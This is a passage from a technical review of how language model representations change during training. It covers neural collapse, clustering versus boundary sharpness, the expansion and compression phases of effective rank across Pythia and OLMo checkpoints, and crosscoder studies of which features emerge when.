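(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖⁴)

The usual version divides by the square of the distance, not the fourth power. Doubling the length of every activation changes only the scale of the clusters, which leaves the usual version unchanged but reduces the fourth-power version to a quarter of its value. Wu and Papyan report that class means become longer with width and training, so the fourth-power version could fall even if the clusters were no tighter relative to the distances between them.

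Abrahao found this problem in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, which had reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. The improvement disappeared with the usual measure. Abrahao does not apply the criticism to Wu and Papyan, but their formula has the same exponent. However, agreement with the nearest-mean rule does not depend on the overall length of the activations, and it generally rose with model size and training. The trend towards collapse in these small models is therefore probably real, though its extent is uncertain. The trend may not carry over to larger models trained on more varied text, where a token such as "the" follows a much wider range of contexts.

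### Clusters in the middle layers

Most measurements of collapse come from the last layers, but experiments on stable regions usually patch an activation much earlier. In Song and colleagues' eight trained models, the ratio of the squared distance between documents to the spread within them was typically close to 1 in the second half of the layers. Collapse would make this ratio very large, as it did in many of their untrained networks with small random weights. Training thus kept documents distinguishable without making their clusters especially tight.

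Clusters in middle layers can also reflect distinctions that disappear near the output. In the artificial languages, inputs of the same colour or shape could stay similar in earlier layers while the last layer became organised by label. In trained language models that answer questions, *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) finds a hierarchy of clusters in the early layers, particularly when the prompt includes worked examples. Fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers, which come to encode the answers. Testing only one layer for clusters could therefore miss the grouping that matters for a boundary.

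### Whether clusters lead to sharp boundaries

Later layers can place a sharp boundary between tight clusters, because training doesn't penalise any response in a gap that contains no activations. For the same reason, the response can also change gradually across the gap, as it did in the example of the sheet with an output of x/10.

Looser clusters need sharper boundaries between them, by the same reasoning as for a threshold that has to tolerate interference. If two clusters each have radius r and their centres are 1 unit apart, an output that is 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other must have a slope of at least 1/(1 − 2r) somewhere. This minimum slope is about 1.1 for a radius of 0.05 and 5 for a radius of 0.4. If training tightened the clusters at the patched layer, the later layers could work with softer boundaries.

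Sharp boundaries after an early layer may also produce tight clusters in a late one. In the one-dimensional model of sharpening, 31 layers would squeeze a group of activations spread over the first 40% of the path into about the first 4%. A correlation between boundary sharpness and clustering in the last layer would therefore not show that the clusters came first.

Tight clusters do not guarantee that a network is robust to small changes in its input. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained VGG and ResNet18 networks for 400 epochs, long enough for the activations of each class to collapse into a tight cluster. They then altered training images imperceptibly so that the networks assigned them to a particular wrong class. This moved the activations almost exactly to the mean of that class. Networks trained on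 altered images were less affected by these changes, although their clusters were looser. Another method of robust training produced much less collapse while fitting the training data equally well.

Papyan and colleagues had found that collapsed networks became harder to fool as training went on, but such networks can still be easy to fool. In both studies, the researchers changed the image rather than a hidden activation, and they chose changes that would defeat the network. The results therefore do not rule out a plateau around the activation in other directions. They do show that a small spread among ordinary inputs reveals little about how the network responds to inputs just outside that set.

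Timing is another reason to doubt a simple link between category clusters and sharp boundaries. Of the stages measured in OLMo-2-1B, category clusters were clearest at about 1 billion tokens and were never as clear again, while boundaries in the original OLMo models sharpened over hundreds of billions of tokens. This is only suggestive because the models and layers differ. If category clusters did cause sharp boundaries, Pythia's boundaries should sharpen quickly in the first thousand steps and then partly soften.

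### Measuring both on the same checkpoints

No one appears to have published a study of both clustering and boundary sharpness on the same checkpoints. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would suit such a study, because their early checkpoints are close enough together to show when clusters first appear. An experimenter could run the same several thousand prompts through the checkpoints at steps 0, 16, 32, 64, 512, 4,000, 32,000 and 143,000.

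Two contexts followed by the same token can have very different predictions and belong in different stable regions, so it would be better to group prompts by how similar their predicted probabilities are at the final checkpoint, and to repeat the analysis with parts of speech. The experimenter would compute the share of variance between groups at the first layer, a middle layer and the second-to-last layer. Applying the same clustering algorithm to random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations would show how much apparent clustering arises without linguistic structure. Abrahao found that such vectors reproduced most of the separation that had seemed to show learned categories.

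At the same checkpoints, the experimenter would interpolate between pairs of activations at the first and middle layers and record the distance between the two activations, the total change in the output and the maximum slope. Because distance and total change both affect the maximum slope, the experimenter should compare same-group and different-group pairs that are equally far apart, and treat pairs whose outputs barely differ separately.

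If clusters help create boundaries, clustering at the patched layer should increase before the maximum slope does, and paths between groups should be steeper than equally long paths within a group. If the slope increases first and clusters then tighten only in later layers, it is more likely that the boundaries produce the clusters. To test causation more directly, an experimenter could train small transformers with an extra penalty on the spread within groups at one layer. Comparing them with identical models trained without the penalty would show whether tighter clusters at that layer make the boundaries after it sharper or softer.

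## Dimensionality of activations over pretraining

The effective dimensionality of a model's activations measures how many directions they spread along. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, the variation could be spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions or lie almost entirely along a few. In several families of language models, effective dimensionality falls, rises and falls again during pretraining, while the loss decreases steadily.

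### Effective rank and the decay exponent

To measure the spread of activations, an experimenter runs several thousand texts through a model, takes the activation at the last token of each, and subtracts the average. The covariance matrix of these activations has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

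Effective rank condenses the spectrum into a number of dimensions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the form of effective rank known as RankMe is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With four shares of 0.25, the sum is ln 4, so RankMe is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, RankMe is about 1.2, although the activations still vary along all four directions.

The decay exponent, αReQ, measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall. It is the value of α for which a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α), best fits the eigenvalues. At α = 1, the second eigenvalue is half the first and the fourth is a quarter of it. At α = 2, they are a quarter and a sixteenth of the first. A higher αReQ normally goes with a lower RankMe. In four dimensions, for example, RankMe is about 3.5 at α = 1 and 2.4 at α = 2.

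RankMe can't exceed a vector's number of dimensions, which complicates comparisons between model sizes. *When Less is More* (2026) studied models that compress a passage into memory vectors. The effective rank of those vectors rose from 857 in Qwen3-0.6B to 1,169 in Qwen3-32B, but their width rose fivefold, so the larger model used a much smaller fraction of its dimensions.

### Three phases of pretraining

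In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked both measures across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia. They used last-layer activations from 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens.

RankMe first fell sharply during what Li and colleagues call the warmup phase, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold in the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that followed, it declined as variance became concentrated along the dominant directions. Intermediate layers went through the same phases, and the result held for different texts, passage lengths and numbers of passages.

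Li and colleagues plot the phases but do not give the token counts at which they begin and end, though some limits can be inferred from the training runs. At step 1,000, or about 4 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B was still producing repetitive text, which they associate with the warmup phase. All three phases fit within Pythia's full run of about 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, may have begun another round of expansion and compression late in its run.

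The sequence of phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The text gives no figures for how the timing of the phases changes with model size.

Two later studies partly agree. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens and found that RankMe rose and then fell, at different times in different layers. They do not describe an initial collapse, but it could have ended before their first saved checkpoint at step 2,000. In Pythia-1.4B, Song and colleagues saw a similar early fall and recovery in the number of directions along which the tokens of one document vary. They also found that the share of late-layer measurements in the small area where trained models settle jumped from almost none to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens.

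Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, show that the first phase depends strongly on the starting weights. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, starting either from random weights or from the pretrained language model. With random weights, the average effective rank across layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. With pretrained weights, it fell from about 50 to 27, though it rose in the middle layers. The initial collapse is therefore not specific to text, and a pretrained model can largely skip it. Before this training, the pretrained model had an effective rank of about 165 on text, compared with 50 on time series, so effective rank depends on the input as well as the model.

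### Abilities that improve during the phases

Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorising short phrases. They compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it there. On factual questions from TriviaQA, that ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. They measured memorisation as the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers. This correlation peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or fell slightly.

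Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during compression.

The TriviaQA result is weak evidence for the claim about longer contexts, because answering a trivia question requires knowing the fact as well as understanding the question. Accuracy could rise because the model has learned rarer facts. This is also a kind of memorisation, but a comparison with five-token phrases would not detect it.

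The table gives the correlation across checkpoints between SciQ accuracy and each spectral measure. It also shows how accuracy changed when Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance or kept only those ten.

| Model | Correlation with RankMe | Correlation with αReQ | Normal accuracy | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −0.759 | 0.810 | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
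| Pythia-1.4B | −0.713 | 0.668 | 86.6% | 85.5% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.635 | 0.694 | 88.4% | 88.0% | 21.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.885 | 0.837 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.616 | 0.540 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% |

Checkpoints with more compact activations thus tended to score higher. But accuracy also improved during the expansion, when RankMe was rising, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Accuracy generally rises with training time, so it will correlate with anything else that trends over training. The paper's p-values, all below 0.003, also overstate the evidence if they treat checkpoints as independent, because each checkpoint continues from the one before.

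Removing directions is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence about cause. Removing the ten directions with the most variance hardly reduced accuracy on SciQ, while a model that kept only those ten did no better than guessing among four answers. Keeping the top 50 raised accuracy to only 31 to 33%. This fits poorly with the idea that compression improves a model by moving useful information into a few dominant directions. The directions that matter could still gain variance during compression if they lie beyond the top 50. Repeating the removal at checkpoints from each phase would show whether the model's reliance on low-variance directions changes.

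### A small model with the same phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues trained a simpler model by gradient descent. Its first matrix turns each input into a short vector, and its second turns that vector into a score for each class, as a language model's unembedding does for tokens. The model went through all three phases when some classes were more frequent than others and the vector had too few dimensions for the number of classes. Language models meet both conditions, as the comparison with image classifiers showed.

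In the simulation, the vectors for frequent classes separate first. The space then expands as the model becomes more confident about those classes. No unused directions remain when the rare classes begin to separate, so the model encodes those classes along existing directions. Most of the new variance is along the dominant direction, and the effective rank falls.

The expansion never turned into compression when all classes were equally frequent, or when there were three dimensions for four classes, which is enough to space the class means evenly, as in neural collapse. Compression also disappeared when squared error replaced the usual cross-entropy loss.

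These controls are good evidence about the small model, but the accompanying theorem explains less than the simulation does. It considers the singular values σᵢ of the matrix of vectors, whose squares are proportional to the variances, and shows that each changes at a speed

|dσᵢ/dt| = η·|gᵢ|·σᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ depends on how well the remaining prediction errors line up with direction i. Larger singular values therefore tend to grow faster. But if gᵢ were the same for every direction, all singular values would grow by the same percentage and RankMe would stay constant. For example, if the values 2 and 1 double to 4 and 2, the variances go from 4 and 1 to 16 and 4, and the shares remain 80% and 20%. Compression requires gᵢ to favour the dominant direction, and the evidence for that comes from the simulation.

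The derivation also assumes that learning from one input doesn't change the outputs for any others, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It describes the vectors just before the class scores, so it doesn't directly explain why the intermediate layers of a transformer go through the same phases.

The language models in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) would allow a closer test, because their output matrices are restricted to between 32 and 2,048 effective dimensions. After 5 billion training tokens, the average benchmark score was 40.1 for the narrowest and 49.0 for the widest, so a bottleneck at the output seems to reduce ability. If the bottleneck also causes the compression phase, RankMe should start to fall earlier in the models with the narrowest outputs.

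### Whether lower rank makes a model better

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt a direct link between geometry and performance in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is a property of the weights, not the activations. The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss could differ in rank by a factor of two or more. Larger batches consistently raised the rank but did not always improve performance, and weaker weight decay lowered the rank with no consistent effect on performance.

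Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the effective rank of last-layer activations varied little between training settings and did not account for the differences in performance. This is consistent with the phases, since effective rank can change greatly during every training run and still end at a similar value in all of them. But the result means that a low RankMe in a finished model is not a reliable sign of ability.

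Cheng and colleagues changed both the rank and the abilities of a model by changing its early training data. They trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations before the usual text. It later had a lower RankMe than a model trained only on text, and it averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the text-only model. The two models predicted text about equally well overall. The result agrees with the correlation Li and colleagues found, but training on logic could have lowered the rank and improved the abilities separately.

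The comparison also slightly favours the models with extra training, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80%. This would have excluded any task on which only the text-trained model reached that score. They completed one full-length run for each kind of training data, so chance differences between runs may also affect the comparison.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

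Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it follow instructions. Li and colleagues measured RankMe through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Stage | What the model learns from | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to instructions | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | Rises |
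| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Falls |

DPO resembles contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one non-matching example. Contrastive learning also increases the dimensionality of activations in image networks.

To see how supervised fine-tuning affects behaviour, Li and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. Later checkpoints fitted new dialogues from that set better, but their loss on a different set, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. Another model compared their chat responses with those of the same checkpoints fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, and the Anthropic versions' win rate fell from 14% to 9% over pretraining.

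The later checkpoints also had a higher RankMe before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues connect this with the checkpoints' greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data. But those checkpoints had also seen more text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank. The rise in RankMe also means that OLMo-2-1B did not keep compressing until the end of pretraining.

For reinforcement learning, they measured the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a competition mathematics problem. After 2,400 training steps, the model did better than before when given 16 attempts but worse when given 256. To see how this can happen, suppose one model always solves problem A and never problem B, while another solves each in 10% of attempts. With one attempt, the first model solves half the problems and the second a tenth. With 256 attempts, the first still solves half, while the second almost certainly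 solves both.

Li and colleagues suggest that compression narrows the range of solutions a model explores. The reward could also narrow that range directly, by concentrating probability on solutions that already work, and the fall in RankMe would then be a by-product. To test this, an experimenter could keep the reward and add a penalty for losing effective rank. If the model still did worse with 256 attempts, compression would not be the cause.

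### How quickly small and large models settle

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, asked a different question about the same Pythia checkpoints: how soon do activations resemble those of the finished model? They studied five sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared the vectors that each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA):

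‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖·‖BᵀB‖)

A and B contain the centred activations of two checkpoints for the same tokens, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If three tokens have one-dimensional activations of −1, 0 and 1 at one checkpoint and −2, 0 and 2 at the other, CKA is 1, because only the scale has changed. If the second checkpoint's activations are instead 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0. Rotating all the activations together does not change CKA.

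After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final checkpoint was 0.8 for the MLP blocks of the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for its attention blocks. In the two smallest models it was about 0.5. The larger models also approached their final state more steadily. Early layers settled first at every size, and the larger models settled faster on average because more of their later layers also settled early.

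Layers that settled early tended to have weight matrices with a higher effective rank. The correlation was strong for attention, between 0.73 and 1.00 depending on model size. For MLP blocks it fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe these results as purely correlational. The results also depend on the cut-offs chosen for early settling and high rank.

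No one appears to have repeated the comparison of settling speeds in another family of models. But later work bears on the problem that motivated it, which is that small Pythia models get worse at predicting text late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model that matched Pythia-14M in everything except the arrangement of its attention and MLP blocks. Its loss did not rise late in training, and the effective rank of its unembedding did not collapse. A version trained with less data and smaller batches had a much lower rank, but its loss did not rise either. So small models don't always get worse late in training, and low rank alone doesn't cause the decline.

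Activations settled sooner in the larger Pythia models, whereas boundary sharpness levelled off later in the larger of the two original OLMo models. Both findings can be true because CKA compares the activations of real text, which can keep their arrangement while the model's response to points between them becomes steeper.

### What the spectrum leaves out

Effective rank has the same limitation. For example, two models with two-dimensional activations can have the same effective rank even though only one has two clusters. In the first model, half of the activations have x = −2 and half have x = 2, with a variance of 0.04 in y. In the second, the activations form a single elongated cloud with a variance of 4 in x and 0.04 in y. Both models have variance shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and a RankMe of 1.06.

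Gaussian imitations, for example, have the same spectrum as the real activations, and therefore the same RankMe and αReQ. The barrier test can separate the two, which no calculation from the spectrum could do. Similarly, a fall in RankMe during training could equally mean that activations are splitting into groups along a few directions or that a single cloud is becoming flatter.

Song and colleagues recover part of the missing information by dividing the squared distance between documents by the spread within them. This ratio would be 400 if the two clusters in the example came from two documents, and zero if two documents were both spread evenly through the elongated cloud. The method requires the document label for each activation, so it can't discover an unknown grouping. Stable regions are defined by how later layers respond to a change, which neither the ratio nor the spectrum describes.

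The timing of the phases and of boundary sharpening can be compared only roughly, because the phases were measured in OLMo-2 and Pythia and the boundaries in the original OLMo models. If OLMo-7B had a similar warmup phase, it was probably over before the 50-billion-token slice. Pythia's activations had begun to compress by 300 billion tokens, whereas the boundaries in OLMo-7B kept sharpening long after that. RankMe changes direction at least twice during training, while Janiak and colleagues report only a rise in maximum slope. If the original OLMo models went through the same phases, their boundaries sharpened during both expansion and compression of the activations.

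## The order in which distinctions are learned

Effective rank and boundary sharpness don't measure the order in which a model learns distinctions. If stable regions split because the model makes finer distinctions, as the commenter on the LASR Labs post suggested, the model should learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. A theory of very simple networks predicts this order, but the evidence from language models is mixed because many of their earliest features respond to single tokens.

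### How the strength of a pattern sets its learning speed

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analysed a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. The input identifies an item and the output lists the item's properties. In one example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move, and each item has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals.

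A singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. The singular value s measures the pattern's strength. During training, the amount a of the pattern that the network has learned rises from a small starting value a₀ to s:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ sets the unit of time. This is the solution of da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ. Growth is slow at first because the update to each matrix is proportional to how much of the pattern the other matrix already carries. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

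t = τ·ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

With initial strength a₀ = 0.01 and time constant τ = 1, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 at t = ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75, and half of a pattern of strength 1 at t = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.3. At t = 1, it has learned 88% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one.

A network with a single matrix learns every pattern at the same relative speed, so both would reach the halfway point together, at about 0.69.

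Two more properties in the four-item example help show why broad categories are stronger patterns. All four items grow, and the plants have roots. The strength of each pattern depends on how the data are scaled, but the ratios between strengths do not.

| Pattern | Strength | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 1.49 |
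| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 2.30 |

All four items contribute to the difference between animals and plants, but only two contribute to the difference between a canary and a salmon. Saxe and colleagues showed that broader branches also have larger singular values in data generated by a branching tree.

Between the second and third stages, the network treats the canary and the salmon as the same average animal and gives each a score of about 0.5 for flying. The salmon's score then falls back to 0. The outputs for two prompts would separate in much the same way if their stable region split.

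Strength matters here, not breadth as such. If birds and fish differ enough, the distinction between them can be stronger than the one between animals and plants, and the network will learn it first. Some narrow categories are too weak to learn at all. For a category of K_o items and K_f properties among N_o items and N_f properties in total, Saxe and colleagues define the coherence

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f)

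where p is the probability that an item in the category has one of its properties and q is the probability elsewhere. The network learns the category only if C is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 1 and q = 0.5, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, but one of 35 and 35 has only 0.97.

### From the theory to transformers

The derivation assumes a linear network that minimises squared error and starts from tiny weights. It also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights barely change over many examples. Transformers are nonlinear, train on cross-entropy and take strongly correlated tokens as input, and their residual connections carry information from the start of training.

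The theory's assumption of linearity matters most for stable regions, because a linear network has none. At every point in training, its output changes at a constant rate as an activation moves along a straight line. The theory can predict when two outputs separate during training, and that this can happen suddenly, but it can't explain why there should be a sharp boundary between them in activation space.

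The predicted order appears in some language experiments. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) groups the words of a simplified TinyStories by whether they lie on the positive or negative side of the strongest patterns. The first two patterns pick out verbs, and combining up to five gives progressively finer groups. The model learned the broader categories faster.

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer learned an artificial grammar with three levels of categories over 150,000 training steps. It had separated the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. Real text has no such clear hierarchy, but Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a similar order in GPT-2 small. When the model learned a construction, its predictions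 reflected the behaviour of a whole class of words before that of individual words.

### How a crosscoder matches features over time

These studies infer what a model has learned from its word vectors or predictions. To follow features inside the model, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint, but each would number its features differently. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. For the same token in the same text, it takes the activation x_c from every checkpoint c and computes one shared list of strengths:

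f = σ(Σ_c W_c·x_c + b)

where σ sets weak or negative values to zero. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation using that checkpoint's own directions:

x_c ≈ b_c + f₁·d₁,c + f₂·d₂,c + …

The crosscoder identifies a feature by the text that activates it, even when the feature's direction changes between checkpoints. The length of the direction vector at each checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there, because the crosscoder's training penalises long vectors that don't improve the reconstruction.

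Suppose a feature responds to a plural noun with strength 2, and its vector is (0.1, 0) at step 512, (0, 0.9) at step 2,000 and (0.4, 0.8) at the end of training. The feature adds a vector of length 0.2 to the activation at the first checkpoint and about 1.8 at the other two. It emerges between the first two checkpoints, while its direction turns by 90 degrees, and then turns another 27 degrees by the end.

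### Features in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features were present in the network before training. These weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and peaked at different times later. Two Pythia-160M models with different random seeds and a GPT-2 model from Stanford had the same turning point.

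Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at that step had to be present in at least 20 of them to last that long. The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features rotated to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They rotated more slowly afterwards, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after this shift.

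Before the turning point, the model mainly learned how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. Features that respond to the previous token came next, appearing in Pythia-6.9B between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeating sequence and help predict how it continues, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M. Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation. The lowest score on the scale was for features that respond to a single token, and the highest was for features that respond to diverse contexts with a common theme. A later, more complex feature could therefore be broader than an early one, so this trend isn't evidence of a broad-to-narrow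 order.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to choose a plural verb. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the choice. Removing the few dozen features with the largest effects disrupted performance across checkpoints, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Random features had far less effect. Features for plural nouns contributed first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. In a harder task, identifying which of two people receives an object, the top features alone did not restore performance.

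### From token detectors to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied verb agreement more closely. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, which they chose where accuracy or activations changed markedly.

| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
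| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

For each feature and checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one. They then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute effects at all checkpoints, so effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table gives the shares for some of the features in Pythia-1B.

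| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Features for particular tokens lost importance, while features for grammatical groups gained it. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift over a longer period. Bayazit and colleagues removed features to validate their measure, but they estimated the shares themselves with a gradient approximation. They interpreted only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, and labelling those features involved judgement.

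After 6 billion training tokens, the multilingual BLOOM-1B had separate features for some concepts in different languages, such as a main-verb detector for English alone. By 341 billion tokens, the most important features for number agreement overlapped more across languages, especially those written in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports a similar order in an English–Japanese model, where meaning became organised within each language first and across languages later. Sampled features also shifted from responding to single tokens to responding to concepts.

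Token detectors could come first even if the model learns broad distinctions before fine ones, because a feature for a single token can separate contexts very coarsely. A model that predicts only from the last token gives the same output after every passage that ends in "the". Its regions, if it has any, would correspond to last tokens, and each would cover a wide variety of passages. When the model learns that "the" in a contract and "the" in a recipe lead to different words, it divides the group of passages that end in "the". In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of prompts with the gentlest transitions also shared their last token.

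Features shared across languages are harder to explain by a process that only splits. A feature for relative pronouns in several languages makes activations more similar in one respect, but the model still has to continue an English sentence in English. The model can therefore merge features without merging stable regions.

### How a crosscoder can mislead

A crosscoder can make a gradual change look sudden. In Ge and colleagues' version, a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its strength multiplied by the length of its vector exceeds a threshold. Suppose the strength is 2, the threshold is 0.5 and the vector's length at four successive checkpoints is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The products are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the feature contributes 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. A feature below the threshold also gets no training signal from the reconstruction at that checkpoint, which could keep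 its vector too short.

Ge and colleagues checked the vector lengths by training separate linear classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, so the lengths broadly track how easy a feature is to detect. The true rise could still be less steep than the measured one. Ge and colleagues also found that some features formed gradually and others abruptly.

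A crosscoder can also split one concept into a series of features. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, three features responded to long passages of repeated text. Each was active during a different period of training, and each started and stopped abruptly. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at any checkpoint, but larger dictionaries used more of them over the whole run. Ge and colleagues attribute this succession to small changes in which text activates the concept. A reader of the plots could mistake this gradual refinement for the loss of one feature and the appearance of another.

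Vector lengths are also relative, because Ge and colleagues rescale all activations to the same average length. The Stanford GPT-2 model starts with large position signals, so features from the random network look weak at first and seem to grow when the position signals shrink.

A crosscoder can miss the subtle distinctions that matter most for region splitting. Leaving out a feature that is rare or changes activations only slightly adds little to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder with a limited dictionary may not learn it. Because all checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, each feature must also respond to the same text at every checkpoint, apart from the effect of the threshold. If a feature for all plural nouns gradually narrows to plural subjects, the crosscoder has to obscure the change or split it between two features.

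### Later studies and the effect of size

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders, rather than one shared dictionary, at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They then matched features whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens were correlated. New features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Features that responded to a wide range of tokens at step 1,000 were much more likely to last than narrower ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

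About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. Between step 1,000 and the end of training, the share of active features linked to these by a tendency to respond to the same tokens rose from 31% to 64% in the smaller model and from 23% to 53% in the larger one. Of the links between features in the hierarchy, 99.6% reflected overlapping contexts rather than one category contained within another, so the pattern only resembles a few broad categories gradually acquiring subdivisions.

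Removing 51 persistent features from Pythia-160M raised its loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for similar features that had not persisted. But most of this effect came from 19 features with unclear meanings, many of which responded to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the 32 clearer features had almost no effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the rest depend on early, meaningful categories. Broad features may also last longer partly because they activate often, which makes them easier to match between checkpoints.

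*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix instead of activations. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. By step 1,000, a linear classifier could recognise all 35 broad word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from the matrix of Pythia-160M. The share of features that peaked early and then decayed depended heavily on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, it fell from 24% to 0.02% when the crosscoder started at step 256.

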